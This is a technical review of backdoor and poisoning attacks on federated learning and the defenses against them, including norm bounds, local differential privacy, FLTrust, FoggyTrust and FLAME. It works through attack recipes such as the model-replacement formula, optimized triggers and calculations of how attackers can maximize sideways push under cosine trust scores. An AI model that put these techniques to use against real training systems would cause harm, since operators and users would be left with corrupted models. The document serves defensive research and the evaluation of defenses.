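In the tests of defenses, the attacker took part in one round out of ten. The CIFAR-10 task had 200 clients, with 10 picked per round. Projected attacks with carefully tuned length constraints succeeded despite clipping, with or without boosting, on both image and sentiment classification. Clipping also failed against an attacker who only poisoned the training data, without trying to limit the update's length. The server shortened those updates, but the attacker could still insert the backdoor gradually.

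Adding enough noise to the shared model stopped the CIFAR-10 backdoor but reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy fell further on Southwest planes that honest clients had labeled correctly, so this defense suppresses rare honest data along with rare backdoors.

These results contradict the more hopeful interpretation of the EMNIST experiment. Clipping worked there against a backdoor that honest clients could correct, but the attacker could avoid that correction by choosing different inputs. However, a backdoor that affects only one airline's planes does limited harm, so clipping would still be valuable if it confined attackers to rare inputs.

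### How triggers save length

Later attacks removed much of that restriction. They use a trigger that the attacker can add to any image, and they optimize the trigger so that the model needs to change less.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FTA*, train a small neural network that generates a faint trigger for each image. They first hold the classifier fixed and train the generator until the classifier tends to give the triggered images the attacker's label, then train the classifier on those images. The triggered images come to resemble the target class in the classifier's internal representation, so the classifier can reuse features it has already learned for that class. The model update therefore has to change the classifier less, which makes it easier to keep the update within a norm bound.

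Their experiments also show why one bound cannot suit every task. In the tenth round, honest updates had a length of about 1.2 on FEMNIST, a federated dataset of handwritten characters, but only 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. A server with a fixed bound of 1 would clip a typical honest update on FEMNIST but let an attacker on Fashion-MNIST send an update more than three times as long as an honest one.

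Qiao and colleagues therefore recomputed the bound every round. The server set aside the longest and shortest updates and used the average length of the rest as the bound. This clearly weakened older attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a larger set of color photographs), but failed to stop them on FEMNIST. The FTA attack performed best overall, and its backdoor success rate on FEMNIST eventually passed 98%.

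The researchers attribute the failure on FEMNIST to the long honest updates, which kept the bound too high to restrain the attacker. That is plausible, but the timing of the attack also differed. The attack on FEMNIST began when the model was already close to convergence, while the other three began at the start of training, when, according to the researchers, honest updates tend to overwhelm malicious ones. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of update length from that of timing.

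### The same attacks at two bounds

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds more directly. The simulation had 100 clients training an image classifier on mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, and the server picked 10 of them at random each round. The attacker controlled one client and had 50 rounds, so the server would pick that client about five times on average. The attacker did not know which defense the server used.

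The DOPA attack also optimizes a trigger. The attacker makes several copies of the shared model and trains them on different parts of its own data with different learning rates, to imitate the variety among honest clients. It then adjusts the trigger to work on all the copies, taking larger steps when the adjustments computed from each copy are similar.

The table gives average backdoor success rates over the ten rounds after the attack ended. Neurotoxin is an older attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that change little during honest training. A3FL is another attack that optimizes its trigger.

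| Attack | Malicious clients | No bound | Bound of 1.0 | Bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.4% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.6% |

A bound of 1.0 worked well against Neurotoxin but had no effect on the other two attacks, so a tester who used only Neurotoxin would overestimate the defense. The tighter bound made a large difference against one A3FL client but a much smaller one against five, as expected from the one-round budget.

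With equal weights, a client that takes part five times under a bound of 0.1 can move the model by at most 5 × 0.1/10, or 0.05 in total. The backdoor still succeeded 90.6% of the time, partly because the trigger does not depend entirely on the poisoned updates. Qin and colleagues tried a trigger from their method on a classifier that had never received a malicious update, and it succeeded 50% of the time, acting as an ordinary adversarial pattern that fools a clean model. No limit on updates can remove that part of the effect, and reporting only the final success rate counts it as a failure of the defense.

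On Tiny-ImageNet, however, DOPA reached 90% under clipping but only 0.9% under Krum, which suggests that the trigger had little effect there unless the server accepted poisoned updates. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences deserve little weight. DOPA even scored lower on Tiny-ImageNet with no defense (78%) than with clipping.

Qin and colleagues' results do not establish that the server should choose a bound of 0.1 or less. Their accuracy figures compare runs with and without the attack, so they do not measure how much the tighter bound itself reduces accuracy. Their runs also began with a trained model. A model learning from scratch has to change more, and a tight bound slows its training by limiting every honest client's updates.

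A convincing test of a bound should therefore report the lengths of honest updates at different stages of training, the accuracy at each bound with no attacker present, and the backdoor success rate of an attacker who trains within that exact bound. It should also apply any optimized trigger to a clean model. DOPA did not adapt its updates to the bound, so even its 90.6% may underestimate what an informed attacker could do.

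### When clients do the clipping

Some systems combine clipping with noise to protect privacy. Under local differential privacy, each client randomizes what it sends, so that the server can learn little about any one training example. The requirement is that for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one example, and any possible message y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

where M is the client's randomized procedure. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise. In one common protocol, LDPSGD, the client clips the gradient from each example to a length C, averages the results, and adds Gaussian noise before each training step.

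This looks like the defense that Sun and colleagues tested, but here the client does the clipping, so a malicious client can skip it. Even a client that clips every step can lengthen its update by taking extra steps, because the rule doesn't limit the length of the finished update.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three such protocols with 2 malicious clients out of 20. Their simplest attack reverses the training objective, so that the client increases the loss instead of reducing it. A stronger one estimates what the honest clients will send and works out which upload would bring the average to a chosen bad model:

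θ_adv = (N · θ_target − (N − m) · θ_est) / m

Here N is the number of clients, m the number of malicious ones, θ_target the model the attacker wants and θ_est its estimate of an honest client's model. With 2 attackers among 20 clients, the upload is 10θ_target − 9θ_est. This is model replacement again, with a correction for the honest clients. The test error rates for LDPSGD were:

| Dataset | No attack | Reversed training, clipping and noise kept | Reversed training, both skipped | Chosen target model, trained with clipping and noise |
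|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 (large model) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Random guessing gives an error rate of about 0.90. On Fashion-MNIST, reversed training did as much damage when the attacker kept the clipping and noise as when it skipped them. The server had no norm bound, so these results show that clipping for privacy does not replace such a bound, not that the bound itself fails.

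A server cannot easily add a bound afterwards either. Wang and colleagues point out that the length of a randomized update may mean little, and in one of the three protocols clients send only two possible values per parameter. Even ordinary Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of 2.7 million parameters has a length of about 0.001 × √2,700,000, or 1.6. The server has to set the bound high enough to admit this noise, and an attacker who leaves the noise out can use all of that length for poison.

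The researchers did build adaptive attacks, but against Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker keeps its update no farther from the center of the honest updates than the closest honest update is. Against the trimmed mean, it keeps each parameter within the range of honest values that would remain after trimming. Both attacks assume the attacker can intercept every honest upload.

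With 15% of clients malicious, the best unadapted attack on LDPSGD with Multi-Krum raised the error rate on Fashion-MNIST from 0.22 to 0.31, while the adapted attack raised it above 0.60. Stronger privacy made attacks easier. At ε = 0.75, malicious clients making up 5% to 10% of the total severely damaged two of the protocols, even with these defenses in place.

That is compatible with the finding that noise helps against backdoors. In the EMNIST experiment, the server clipped the updates and then added a small amount of noise, chosen to disrupt a delicate backdoor. Here the clients add much more noise, which slows honest learning and spreads honest updates apart, and the attacker only wants to make the model worse.

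### Two bounds in peer-to-peer learning

A single bound must both let honest updates through and hold malicious ones back. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) separates these two purposes in a system with no central server, where each client keeps its own model and combines its own update with those of its neighbors.

The first experiment used a single bound throughout, with 60 clients training models to recognize handwritten digits and 10% of them malicious. With a bound of 0.05, the models did not learn. A bound of 0.25 cut the backdoor success rate from 100% to 40%, but accuracy fell sharply. Bounds of 0.5 and 1 reduced accuracy less but let the backdoor success rate rise back toward 100%.

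In the next test, each client used a bound of 1 for its own update and 0.1 for each neighbor's. After 200 rounds, the backdoor success rate was 0 and accuracy was 96%. An honest client knows that its own update is honest, so it can trust that update more than its neighbors'. The smaller bound limits a malicious neighbor's update to a tenth of the length the client allows for its own.

On non-IID data the defense also stopped the backdoor, but the models learned more slowly. On CIFAR-10, clipping in the early rounds could prevent the clients' models from reaching a common starting point. The researchers therefore trained without clipping, and so without its protection, until accuracy began to improve after roughly 50 rounds.

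The success rate of 0 was measured with an attacker who had not adapted to the defense. In the digit experiments, the attacker trained on images with a fixed trigger and multiplied its update by ten, which is what clipping handles best. Syros and colleagues leave testing an attacker who knows both bounds to future work. Edge-case backdoors and optimized triggers would be obvious attacks to test, since neither needs a long update.

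The idea is also hard to transfer to a central server, which normally has no update of its own to trust and would need a root dataset to produce one.

### What a length limit still buys

Without a norm bound, a single client can replace the shared model with any model it likes in one round. A bound reliably prevents this. If the server averages updates from 100 clients and limits each update to length 1, one client would have to take part 200 times to move the model a distance of 2, even if honest training reversed none of that movement. If the server picks those 100 clients at random from 10,000, each client takes part in about one round in 100, so the attack would need about 20,000 rounds. This protection follows from the arithmetic of averaging, so it holds whatever the attacker knows, provided the server enforces the bound itself and does not let clients inflate their weights in the average.

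The bound also weakens crude attacks. A bound of 1.0 cut the success rate of Neurotoxin with ten malicious clients from 63.5% to 3.4%. A bound above the usual length of honest updates need not reduce accuracy much.

But an attacker seldom needs to move the model by 2. A backdoor for rare inputs, or one with an optimized trigger, can work after a much smaller change, and small changes can add up over many rounds. No published test has identified a bound that protects against these attacks and is known to keep the model's accuracy acceptable. A norm bound is useful as a first layer of defense, but a server that relies on it alone has no control over the direction of the attacker's updates.

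## Testing a trust score based on a reference update

A trust score restricts the direction of an update, so the server must first estimate where an honest update would point. In FLTrust, that estimate comes from a root dataset that the operator collects and labels. Cao and colleagues used only 100 examples by default. As an example of collecting such data, they cite Google, whose employees typed on Gboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction.

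*XFED* acknowledges that a root dataset helps defend against poisoning, but objects that using one violates the principle that a federated server holds no client data. This objection is weak when employees can produce the examples, but stronger when only the clients have suitable data.

### The rule, step by step

In each round, the server trains the current shared model on the root dataset, using the same procedure as the clients. This gives the reference update g₀. The server then processes the client updates g₁ to g_n as follows:

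1. It computes each update's cosine similarity to the reference: c_i = cos(g_i, g₀).
2. It sets negative values to zero, which gives the trust score: TS_i = max(0, c_i).
3. It rescales each update to the length of the reference: ḡ_i = (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: g = (TS₁ḡ₁ + … + TS_nḡ_n) / (TS₁ + … + TS_n).

Finally, it adds αg to the shared model, where α is the server's learning rate.

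Suppose the reference update is (3, 4) and three clients send (4, 3), (40, 0) and (−3, −4). Their trust scores are 0.96, 0.6 and 0. Rescaling turns (40, 0) into (5, 0), and the weighted average is about (4.4, 1.8). A plain average would be (13.7, −0.3), almost entirely because of the second client's update.

Rescaling also lengthens short updates, so an attacker can affect the result only through the direction of its update. The combined update can never be longer than the reference, which gives FLTrust a norm bound that adapts to the task and the stage of training. A client also gains nothing by overstating its number of examples, because the weights do not depend on that number.

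### What each step contributes

Cao and colleagues removed or changed FLTrust's steps one at a time. The table gives test error rates on non-IID MNIST (q = 0.5) with 20% of clients malicious. Fang and colleagues built the trimmed-mean attack against the trimmed-mean rule, and the adaptive attack targets FLTrust.

| Version | No attack | Trimmed-mean attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
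| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reference update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Keeping negative scores ruins the model even without an attacker. One likely reason is that the server divides each score by the sum of all the scores. If three ordinary updates score 0.3, 0.3 and −0.5, the sum is 0.1 and the weights become 3, 3 and −5, so the server enlarges all three updates and reverses the last one.

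Under the model replacement attack, removing the rescaling raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.94. With rescaling, the backdoor success rate was zero.

The rise in error rate to 0.94 when the reference update is included is harder to explain. The server gave its own update a score of 1, and Cao and colleagues argue that this gives a very small dataset too much influence relative to honest clients. But training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 0.21, so overreliance on that dataset cannot by itself explain 0.94. The result is worth retesting because an operator might reasonably expect a trusted update to make the average safer.

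### The adaptive test

Cao and colleagues inserted FLTrust's rule into the framework of Fang and colleagues, which searches for the malicious updates that push the combined update furthest against the direction it would take without an attack. The attacker had full knowledge, including the reference update and every honest update. Because the server discards each update's length, the attacker only had to search for a direction, represented by a vector e of length 1.

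The exact gradient of the attacker's objective h was impractical to compute, so they estimated it by random probing:

∇h ≈ u · [h(e + γu) − h(e)] / γ

Here u is a random vector and γ is a small number (0.005). The attacker nudges e along u, measures how much h changes, and moves e along u in proportion to that change. It starts from the trimmed-mean attack and makes 100 such steps for each malicious client in each round.

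With 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate on all six datasets was at most 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. The largest differences were on CIFAR-10 (0.20 against 0.16) and Fashion-MNIST (0.14 against 0.10). On IID MNIST, FLTrust matched plain averaging without an attack, at an error rate of 0.04, even when 60% of clients were malicious. On the other datasets, it tolerated roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients. FLTrust doesn't rely on a majority of clients being honest, unlike defenses that are based on the main group of updates, which fail when most clients are malicious.

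This result is strong if the attack's search was good, but the evidence on that is mixed. In a model with 100,000 parameters, 100 random directions capture on average only about 3% of the length of a gradient. On all six datasets, the adaptive attack produced the same error rate, to two decimals, as the trimmed-mean attack from which it started. Either the trimmed-mean attack was already close to the best available, or the search was too weak to improve on it much. However, when the root dataset was biased, the adaptive attack did far more damage than the trimmed-mean attack, so the search can find weaknesses when they are large enough. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

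They also prove a bound that holds for any number of malicious clients. With high probability, the distance between the learned model w_t and the best possible model w* satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

The first term shrinks as the number of rounds t grows, at a rate ρ that depends on the loss and the learning rate. The second term remains, and in it

Δ₁ = σ₁ · √(2/|D₀|) · √(d · log 6 + log(3/δ))

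where |D₀| is the size of the root dataset, d the number of parameters, σ₁ a measure of how much gradients vary between examples, and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. With 100 root examples and 100,000 parameters, Δ₁ is about 60σ₁, which may allow a very inaccurate model. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (a single valley that curves upward everywhere), which neural networks do not have, and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data.

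### What the test left out

The attacker in this test wanted to increase the error rate on ordinary inputs. For backdoors, Cao and colleagues tried only model replacement, which loses its main advantage when the server rescales updates. That attack succeeded at most 3% of the time against FLTrust. They did not test a backdoor trained to earn a high trust score.

The attacker also planned only one round at a time, a weakness that PoisonedFL was designed to avoid.

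The clients and the server each took one training step per round, so each update was a gradient on a single batch. When clients take many steps on their own data, their updates drift apart, which changes the honest clients' scores an attacker must compete with.

Every client took part in every round, so the malicious share was always exactly 20%. If a server instead picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, at least four of the ten will be malicious in about one round in nine. FLTrust tolerated average shares that high, but the test did not cover shares that vary from round to round.

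### How far accepted updates can push the model sideways

FLTrust rejects any update that points against the reference, but as with any cosine threshold, an attacker can still push the model in a direction at right angles to the reference.

Suppose all updates have already been rescaled to the reference length, which counts as 1. There are h honest clients, each with a trust score of k, and m malicious ones, each with a score of c. The attackers' share of the total weight is

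share = mc / (mc + hk)

If all the attackers push in the same sideways direction, they move the model that way by

push = share · √(1 − c²)

A higher score gives the attackers more weight but leaves less of each update for pushing sideways. With 80 honest clients at a cosine of 0.3 and 20 malicious ones, the trade-off looks like this:

| Malicious cosine | Attackers' share of the weight | Sideways push | Combined movement along the reference |
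|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.63 | 34% | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 45% | 0 | 0.62 |

The attacker's best choice of c, the cosine similarity between a malicious update and the reference update, solves c³ + 2ac² = a. Here a = hk/m, where h is the cosine similarity of an honest update to the reference, k is the number of honest clients and m is the number of attackers. When attackers make up 20% of the clients and h is 0.3, a is 1.2 and c is about 0.63. The attackers then hold 34% of the weight, because their updates are more similar to the reference than the honest ones are.

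A sideways push of 0.27 is large compared with what honest clients produce by accident. If their sideways components are unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel out and leave a movement of about 0.07.

In the last column, the model moves 0.41 along the reference in each round with the attackers, compared with 0.3 with only honest clients. Training on the root data's task may therefore even appear to go better, which suits a backdoor attacker.

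An untargeted attacker cannot reverse that movement, but it can push against what honest clients have learned from examples that the root dataset lacks. An honest update with a cosine of 0.3 has a component of length 0.95 at right angles to the reference. Some of that component is noise, and some is what the clients learned from those examples.

The calculation assumes that the attackers know the reference direction, which the server keeps secret. They can estimate it by training honestly. If 20 attackers average 20 honest updates that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the reference, and the updates' deviations from the reference are uncorrelated, the average has a cosine of about 0.81 with the reference. The largest push then falls only from 0.27 to about 0.23. If each attacker uses only its own honest update, the largest push is about 0.11, so cooperation roughly doubles it.

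Two experiments are consistent with this explanation, although neither tests it directly. Zhang and colleagues ranked FLTrust and the spectral defense DnC as the most effective defenses against attacks that manipulate updates directly. When they raised the malicious share from 10% to 48% of 50 clients on MNIST, both defenses lost only about 1% of accuracy. The same two defenses did relatively poorly against attackers who trained normally on poisoned data. These updates still largely agree with the update trained on the root dataset, so they should receive positive scores.

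In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that extra local training made malicious updates less opposed to FLTrust's reference update. When they combined this training with a method that confines the poison to a small part of the network, FLTrust's error rate under the trimmed-mean attack rose from 0.109 to 0.576 on IID data.

The damage from a push of 0.27 depends on the model and the backdoor. A test of FLTrust should therefore train backdoors at several target cosines, including values above the honest average, and report both the attackers' share of the weight and the backdoor success rate.

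### Faker and the difference between a model and an update

Faker, an attack that Wang, Hu and Zou present in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023), exploits the fact that many different vectors have the same cosine similarity to a given one. The attacker trains an honest local model with parameters w₁ to w_J and multiplies each parameter w_j by its own positive factor a_j. Against FLTrust, it chooses the factors to maximize

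f = [Σ w_j²a_j / Σ w_j²a_j²] · Σ a_j

The bracketed part is meant to keep the poisoned model similar to the honest one in direction and length, while the second part rewards large changes. To save time, the attacker can fix all but one of the factors and calculate the last from a formula. In the experiments, the parameters fell into two groups, such as the output layer and everything else, with one factor for each.

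The table gives FLTrust's test error rates with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Fewer classes per client means more uneven data. The older attack adapts the one by Fang and colleagues.

| Classes per client | Dataset | No attack | Older attack | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (IID) | MNIST | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10 (IID) | Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 10 (IID) | CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
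| 5 | MNIST | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 2 | MNIST | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

With five classes per client and a single malicious client, Faker raised the error rate by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Faker, the attack that produced these seemingly very bad results for FLTrust, does not model the defense's rule faithfully. FLTrust compares updates, but Faker measures similarity between full models and uses the attacker's own model in place of the server's reference.

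An example with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the shared model is (10, 10) and the reference update is (0.3, 0.4). An honest client sends the same update, so its full model is (10.3, 10.4). The attacker multiplies the first parameter by 0.9, which gives (9.27, 10.4). The cosine similarity between the two full models is 0.999, because the shared model they both started from dominates them. But the attacker's update is (−0.73, 0.4), and its cosine similarity with the reference update is −0.14, so FLTrust would give it a score of zero.

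The same confusion may have affected the version of FLTrust used in the experiments. Wang and colleagues describe the FLTrust server as comparing clients' models with a clean model. In their tests with five classes per client, FLTrust accepted every malicious submission in all 100 rounds, even those from the older attacks, which try to move the model backward. Cosine similarities between full models are nearly always positive, so a server that compared full models would behave this way. Comparing full models would also explain why an older attack raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.75 or more, whereas Cao and colleagues measured 0.20 under attacks from the same family.

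Other numbers are also puzzling. On MNIST, Faker did far more damage with five classes per client than with either two or ten. With half of the clients malicious, the paper reports an MNIST error rate of 0.11 in one table and 0.90 in another. The general point about cosine similarity is correct, and the sideways calculation above depends on it, but Faker's results are weak evidence about FLTrust as Cao and colleagues defined it.

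### Scoring a random part of each submission

Wang and colleagues propose defending against Faker by computing similarity on a random subset of parameters. The server waits for all submissions, then picks about half of the parameters and scores only those, so the attacker cannot know in advance which ones will be scored.

In their experiments with FLTrust and 20% of clients malicious, this reduced the error rate under Faker from 0.90 to 0.10 on MNIST, from 0.60 to 0.18 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.85 to 0.55 on CIFAR-10. All three are within 0.01 of the rates without an attack. A defense that tests every submitted model on clean data and rejects those with unusual error rates gave the same results to two decimals.

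It is not clear why random subsets should help so much. In a vector with 100,000 entries of similar importance, the cosine similarity computed on a random half usually differs from the full value by less than 0.01. An attacker whose update has a cosine of 0.63 with the reference will therefore score about 0.63 on almost any random half. Random selection could expose an attacker who relies on a few very large entries, but not one who spreads the poison across the network. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the random scoring.

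### When the root dataset is unrepresentative

The reliability of FLTrust's trust scores depends on its reference update. Suppose the first entry of an update represents progress on all ten digits and the second represents extra progress on the digit 1. An honest client sends (1, 0). If the root dataset is representative, the reference is also (1, 0), and the client's score is 1. If the root dataset consists mostly of 1s, the reference might be (1, 2), and the same client update would then score 1/√5, or about 0.45.

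When honest clients score lower, attackers who know the reference get a larger share of the weight. In the earlier calculation, cutting the honest cosine from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the attackers' share at their best cosine from 34% to 49%, and raises the largest sideways push from 0.27 to 0.40. Attackers who must estimate the reference from their own clients' data gain less, because the bias also makes their estimates worse.

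Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing fraction of the 100 root examples from a single class. Each cell shows the test error rate without an attack, then the rate under the adaptive attack when 20% of clients are malicious. CH-MNIST contains tissue images from colorectal cancer patients.

| Dataset | Representative root data | 40% from one class | 60% from one class | 80% from one class |
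|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (q = 0.5) | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 |

FLTrust worked well when the root dataset was moderately biased, but failed abruptly when the bias was greater. On Fashion-MNIST with 60% of the root data from one class, the error rate was 0.15 without an attack and 0.90 under the adaptive attack. An operator who checked the root dataset by training without attackers would probably have missed the problem.

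The adaptive search also improved on the attack it started from. In the same Fashion-MNIST test, that trimmed-mean attack reached only 0.21.

Over-representing one class is a simple kind of mismatch. Root data may also come from different cameras, regions or periods than the clients' data, and the experiments don't measure how much of that kind of mismatch FLTrust can tolerate. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an attacker poisons the root dataset, which could happen if, for instance, the operator collected it from the internet.

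### Separate references for separate groups

If clients fall into natural groups, a single reference update may suit none of them well. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives each group its own intermediate server, called a fog node, with a separate root dataset. The fog node runs FLTrust on its group's updates and sends the result to the central server, which combines the groups' results by plain averaging or a similar rule.

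They tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, divided into ten groups by the most common class in each client's data. The table compares test error rates on CIFAR-10 with those Cao and colleagues originally reported for FLTrust. The FoggyTrust column is for the version with plain averaging between groups.

| Attack | FLTrust, original test | FLTrust, rerun | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
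| None | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Label flipping | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Krum attack | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Trimmed-mean attack | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

FoggyTrust kept most of its accuracy under the Krum and trimmed-mean attacks, while FLTrust lost much of its own. FoggyTrust did slightly worse than FLTrust on label flipping. Rassou and Gonzalez attribute this to the small groups, since a few bad scores matter more with only ten clients.

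The gap between the first two columns matters just as much. Rassou and Gonzalez built on the official code and used the same main settings, but could not reproduce the original accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. They suspect an undisclosed starting point or a preprocessing step. FLTrust's margin also disappeared in their rerun, where attacks not designed for FLTrust added about 0.2 to its error rate, compared with at most 0.02 in the original test. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the rerun supported the original claims, with error rates under attack at most about 0.03 higher than without one. FLTrust's margin on CIFAR-10 should therefore count as unsettled.

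FoggyTrust's advantage may partly come from having more clean data. Each of its ten groups had 100 root examples, so it used 1,000, while FLTrust used only 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez split 100 examples among the groups on MNIST, FoggyTrust's error rate without an attack rose from 0.04 to 0.21. They did not test FLTrust with 1,000 examples. They also sorted clients by their most common class, information a real server would not have.

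The second level also creates a new target, because the central server doesn't compute trust scores for the groups. An attacker who controls all ten clients in one group therefore largely controls a tenth of the final average.

Rassou and Gonzalez also used photographs from wildlife cameras in three African regions, with one group for each region. The trimmed-mean attack raised FLTrust's error rate from 0.36 to 0.57, but FoggyTrust's only from 0.35 to 0.40. Plain averaging without any defense did best in every setting, including under attack. Weather, lighting and camera positions varied so much within each region that even a local reference was unreliable. The runs lasted only 200 rounds, so the ranking might change with longer training.

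### Fine-tuning with a root dataset left over from earlier training

A provider that first trains a model centrally already has clean data and can keep some of it as a root dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust in this situation for a summer school. They took a pretrained image model and trained it centrally to recognize ten kinds of sketches. Ten clients with non-IID data then spent 50 rounds fine-tuning only the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, about 1.3% of the network. The server kept 1,000 sketches as its root dataset.

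Malicious clients added a small pattern of white pixels to 20% of their training sketches and labeled the altered sketches as donuts. Otherwise they followed the normal procedure.

| Malicious clients | Attackers' weight, plain averaging | Attackers' weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.87% | 1.76% |
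| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.27% | 4.02% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.71% | 50.20% |

Without an attack, the model classified about 0.4% of the marked sketches as donuts. With three malicious clients, FLTrust brought the attack's success rate close to that figure, and accuracy on ordinary sketches stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its level without an attack.

FLTrust achieved this without rejecting any client, because every client had a positive trust score in every round of every run. With three malicious clients, honest clients scored 0.42 on average and malicious ones 0.22. The malicious scores were well above zero because most of the attackers' data was clean, so their updates still mostly agreed with the reference update.

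The attackers' weight fell by about half, but their success rate fell by more than 90%. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that the rescaling also helped, because plain averaging used each malicious update at its full length. The protection was incomplete, since with five malicious clients the success rate was still rising slowly at the end, from 3.00% in round 40 to 4.02% in round 50.

Several features of the test favored the defense. The root dataset came from the same distribution as the sketches used to measure accuracy. The attackers could retrain only the last layer, so they depended on any traces of the pixel pattern that the other layers already detected. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once.

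The main limitation is that the attackers did nothing to raise their trust scores, so the figure of 1.76% applies only to attackers who ignore the defense. In the sideways calculation, with seven honest clients at a cosine of 0.42, three attackers can push the last layer furthest by aiming for a cosine of about 0.62. That would raise their share of the weight from 18% to 39%, more than they had under plain averaging, and let them push the layer sideways by 0.30 of the reference length in each round. FLTrust's rescaling would still limit the length of their updates, so the backdoor might remain weaker than under plain averaging. Perifanis and Pavlidis plan to test attackers who make their updates resemble honest ones.

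## Testing clustering and spectral filters

Clustering and spectral filters compare clients' updates with one another, so unlike FLTrust, they don't need clean data to produce a reference update. They assume that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble poisoned ones. An attacker with a fixed number of clients cannot become the majority, but it can choose how closely its updates resemble honest ones.

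### How FLAME works

In each round, FLAME's server processes the n updates as follows:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates.
2. It runs the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN with a minimum group size of n/2 + 1. Only one group can be that large, and the server discards every update outside it.
3. It computes S, the median length of all n updates, including the discarded ones, and scales any longer accepted update down to S.
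4. It averages the accepted updates with equal weights.
5. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new model, with standard deviation σ = λS, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Here ε and δ are the parameters of differential privacy, and smaller values mean more noise.

FLAME sets a minimum group size to address a weakness in Auror, an older defense that always splits the updates into two groups and discards the smaller one. An attacker can have a few of its clients send random updates, which form the smaller group, while its poisoned updates stay in the larger group with the honest ones. FLAME treats every update outside the majority group as an outlier, however many groups the attacker creates. Taking the median over all updates keeps S within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest.

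Nguyen and colleagues use clustering to remove the updates that point far from the rest, so that a little noise can counter the malicious updates that clustering misses. They tested this on network traffic from smart-home devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, which cut accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, σ = 0.01 was enough to remove it, and accuracy was 100%. Their proof that noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, so for neural networks the evidence is experimental.

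On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale attack from 82% to 0%, even though about 14% of the updates that passed the clustering step were malicious. Clipping and noise must have caused much of the reduction.

A test therefore has to include every step of the defense. Nguyen and colleagues describe another research group that claimed to bypass FLAME after implementing only the clustering, and later corrected its paper. What the code compares also matters. The FLAME paper's text describes angles between updates, but its pseudocode computes distances between full local models. These can differ greatly, as the Faker example showed, so the two versions of FLAME can accept different clients.

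### FLAME's original adaptive tests

Nguyen and colleagues ran three adaptive tests on the smart-home data, where the attacker wants the model to classify malware traffic as normal. In the first, 40 malicious clients out of 100 inserted up to eight different backdoors. In the second, each malicious client inserted four. In the third, the attacker added enough noise to its models to change their cosine distances without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor success rate was 0% in all three tests.

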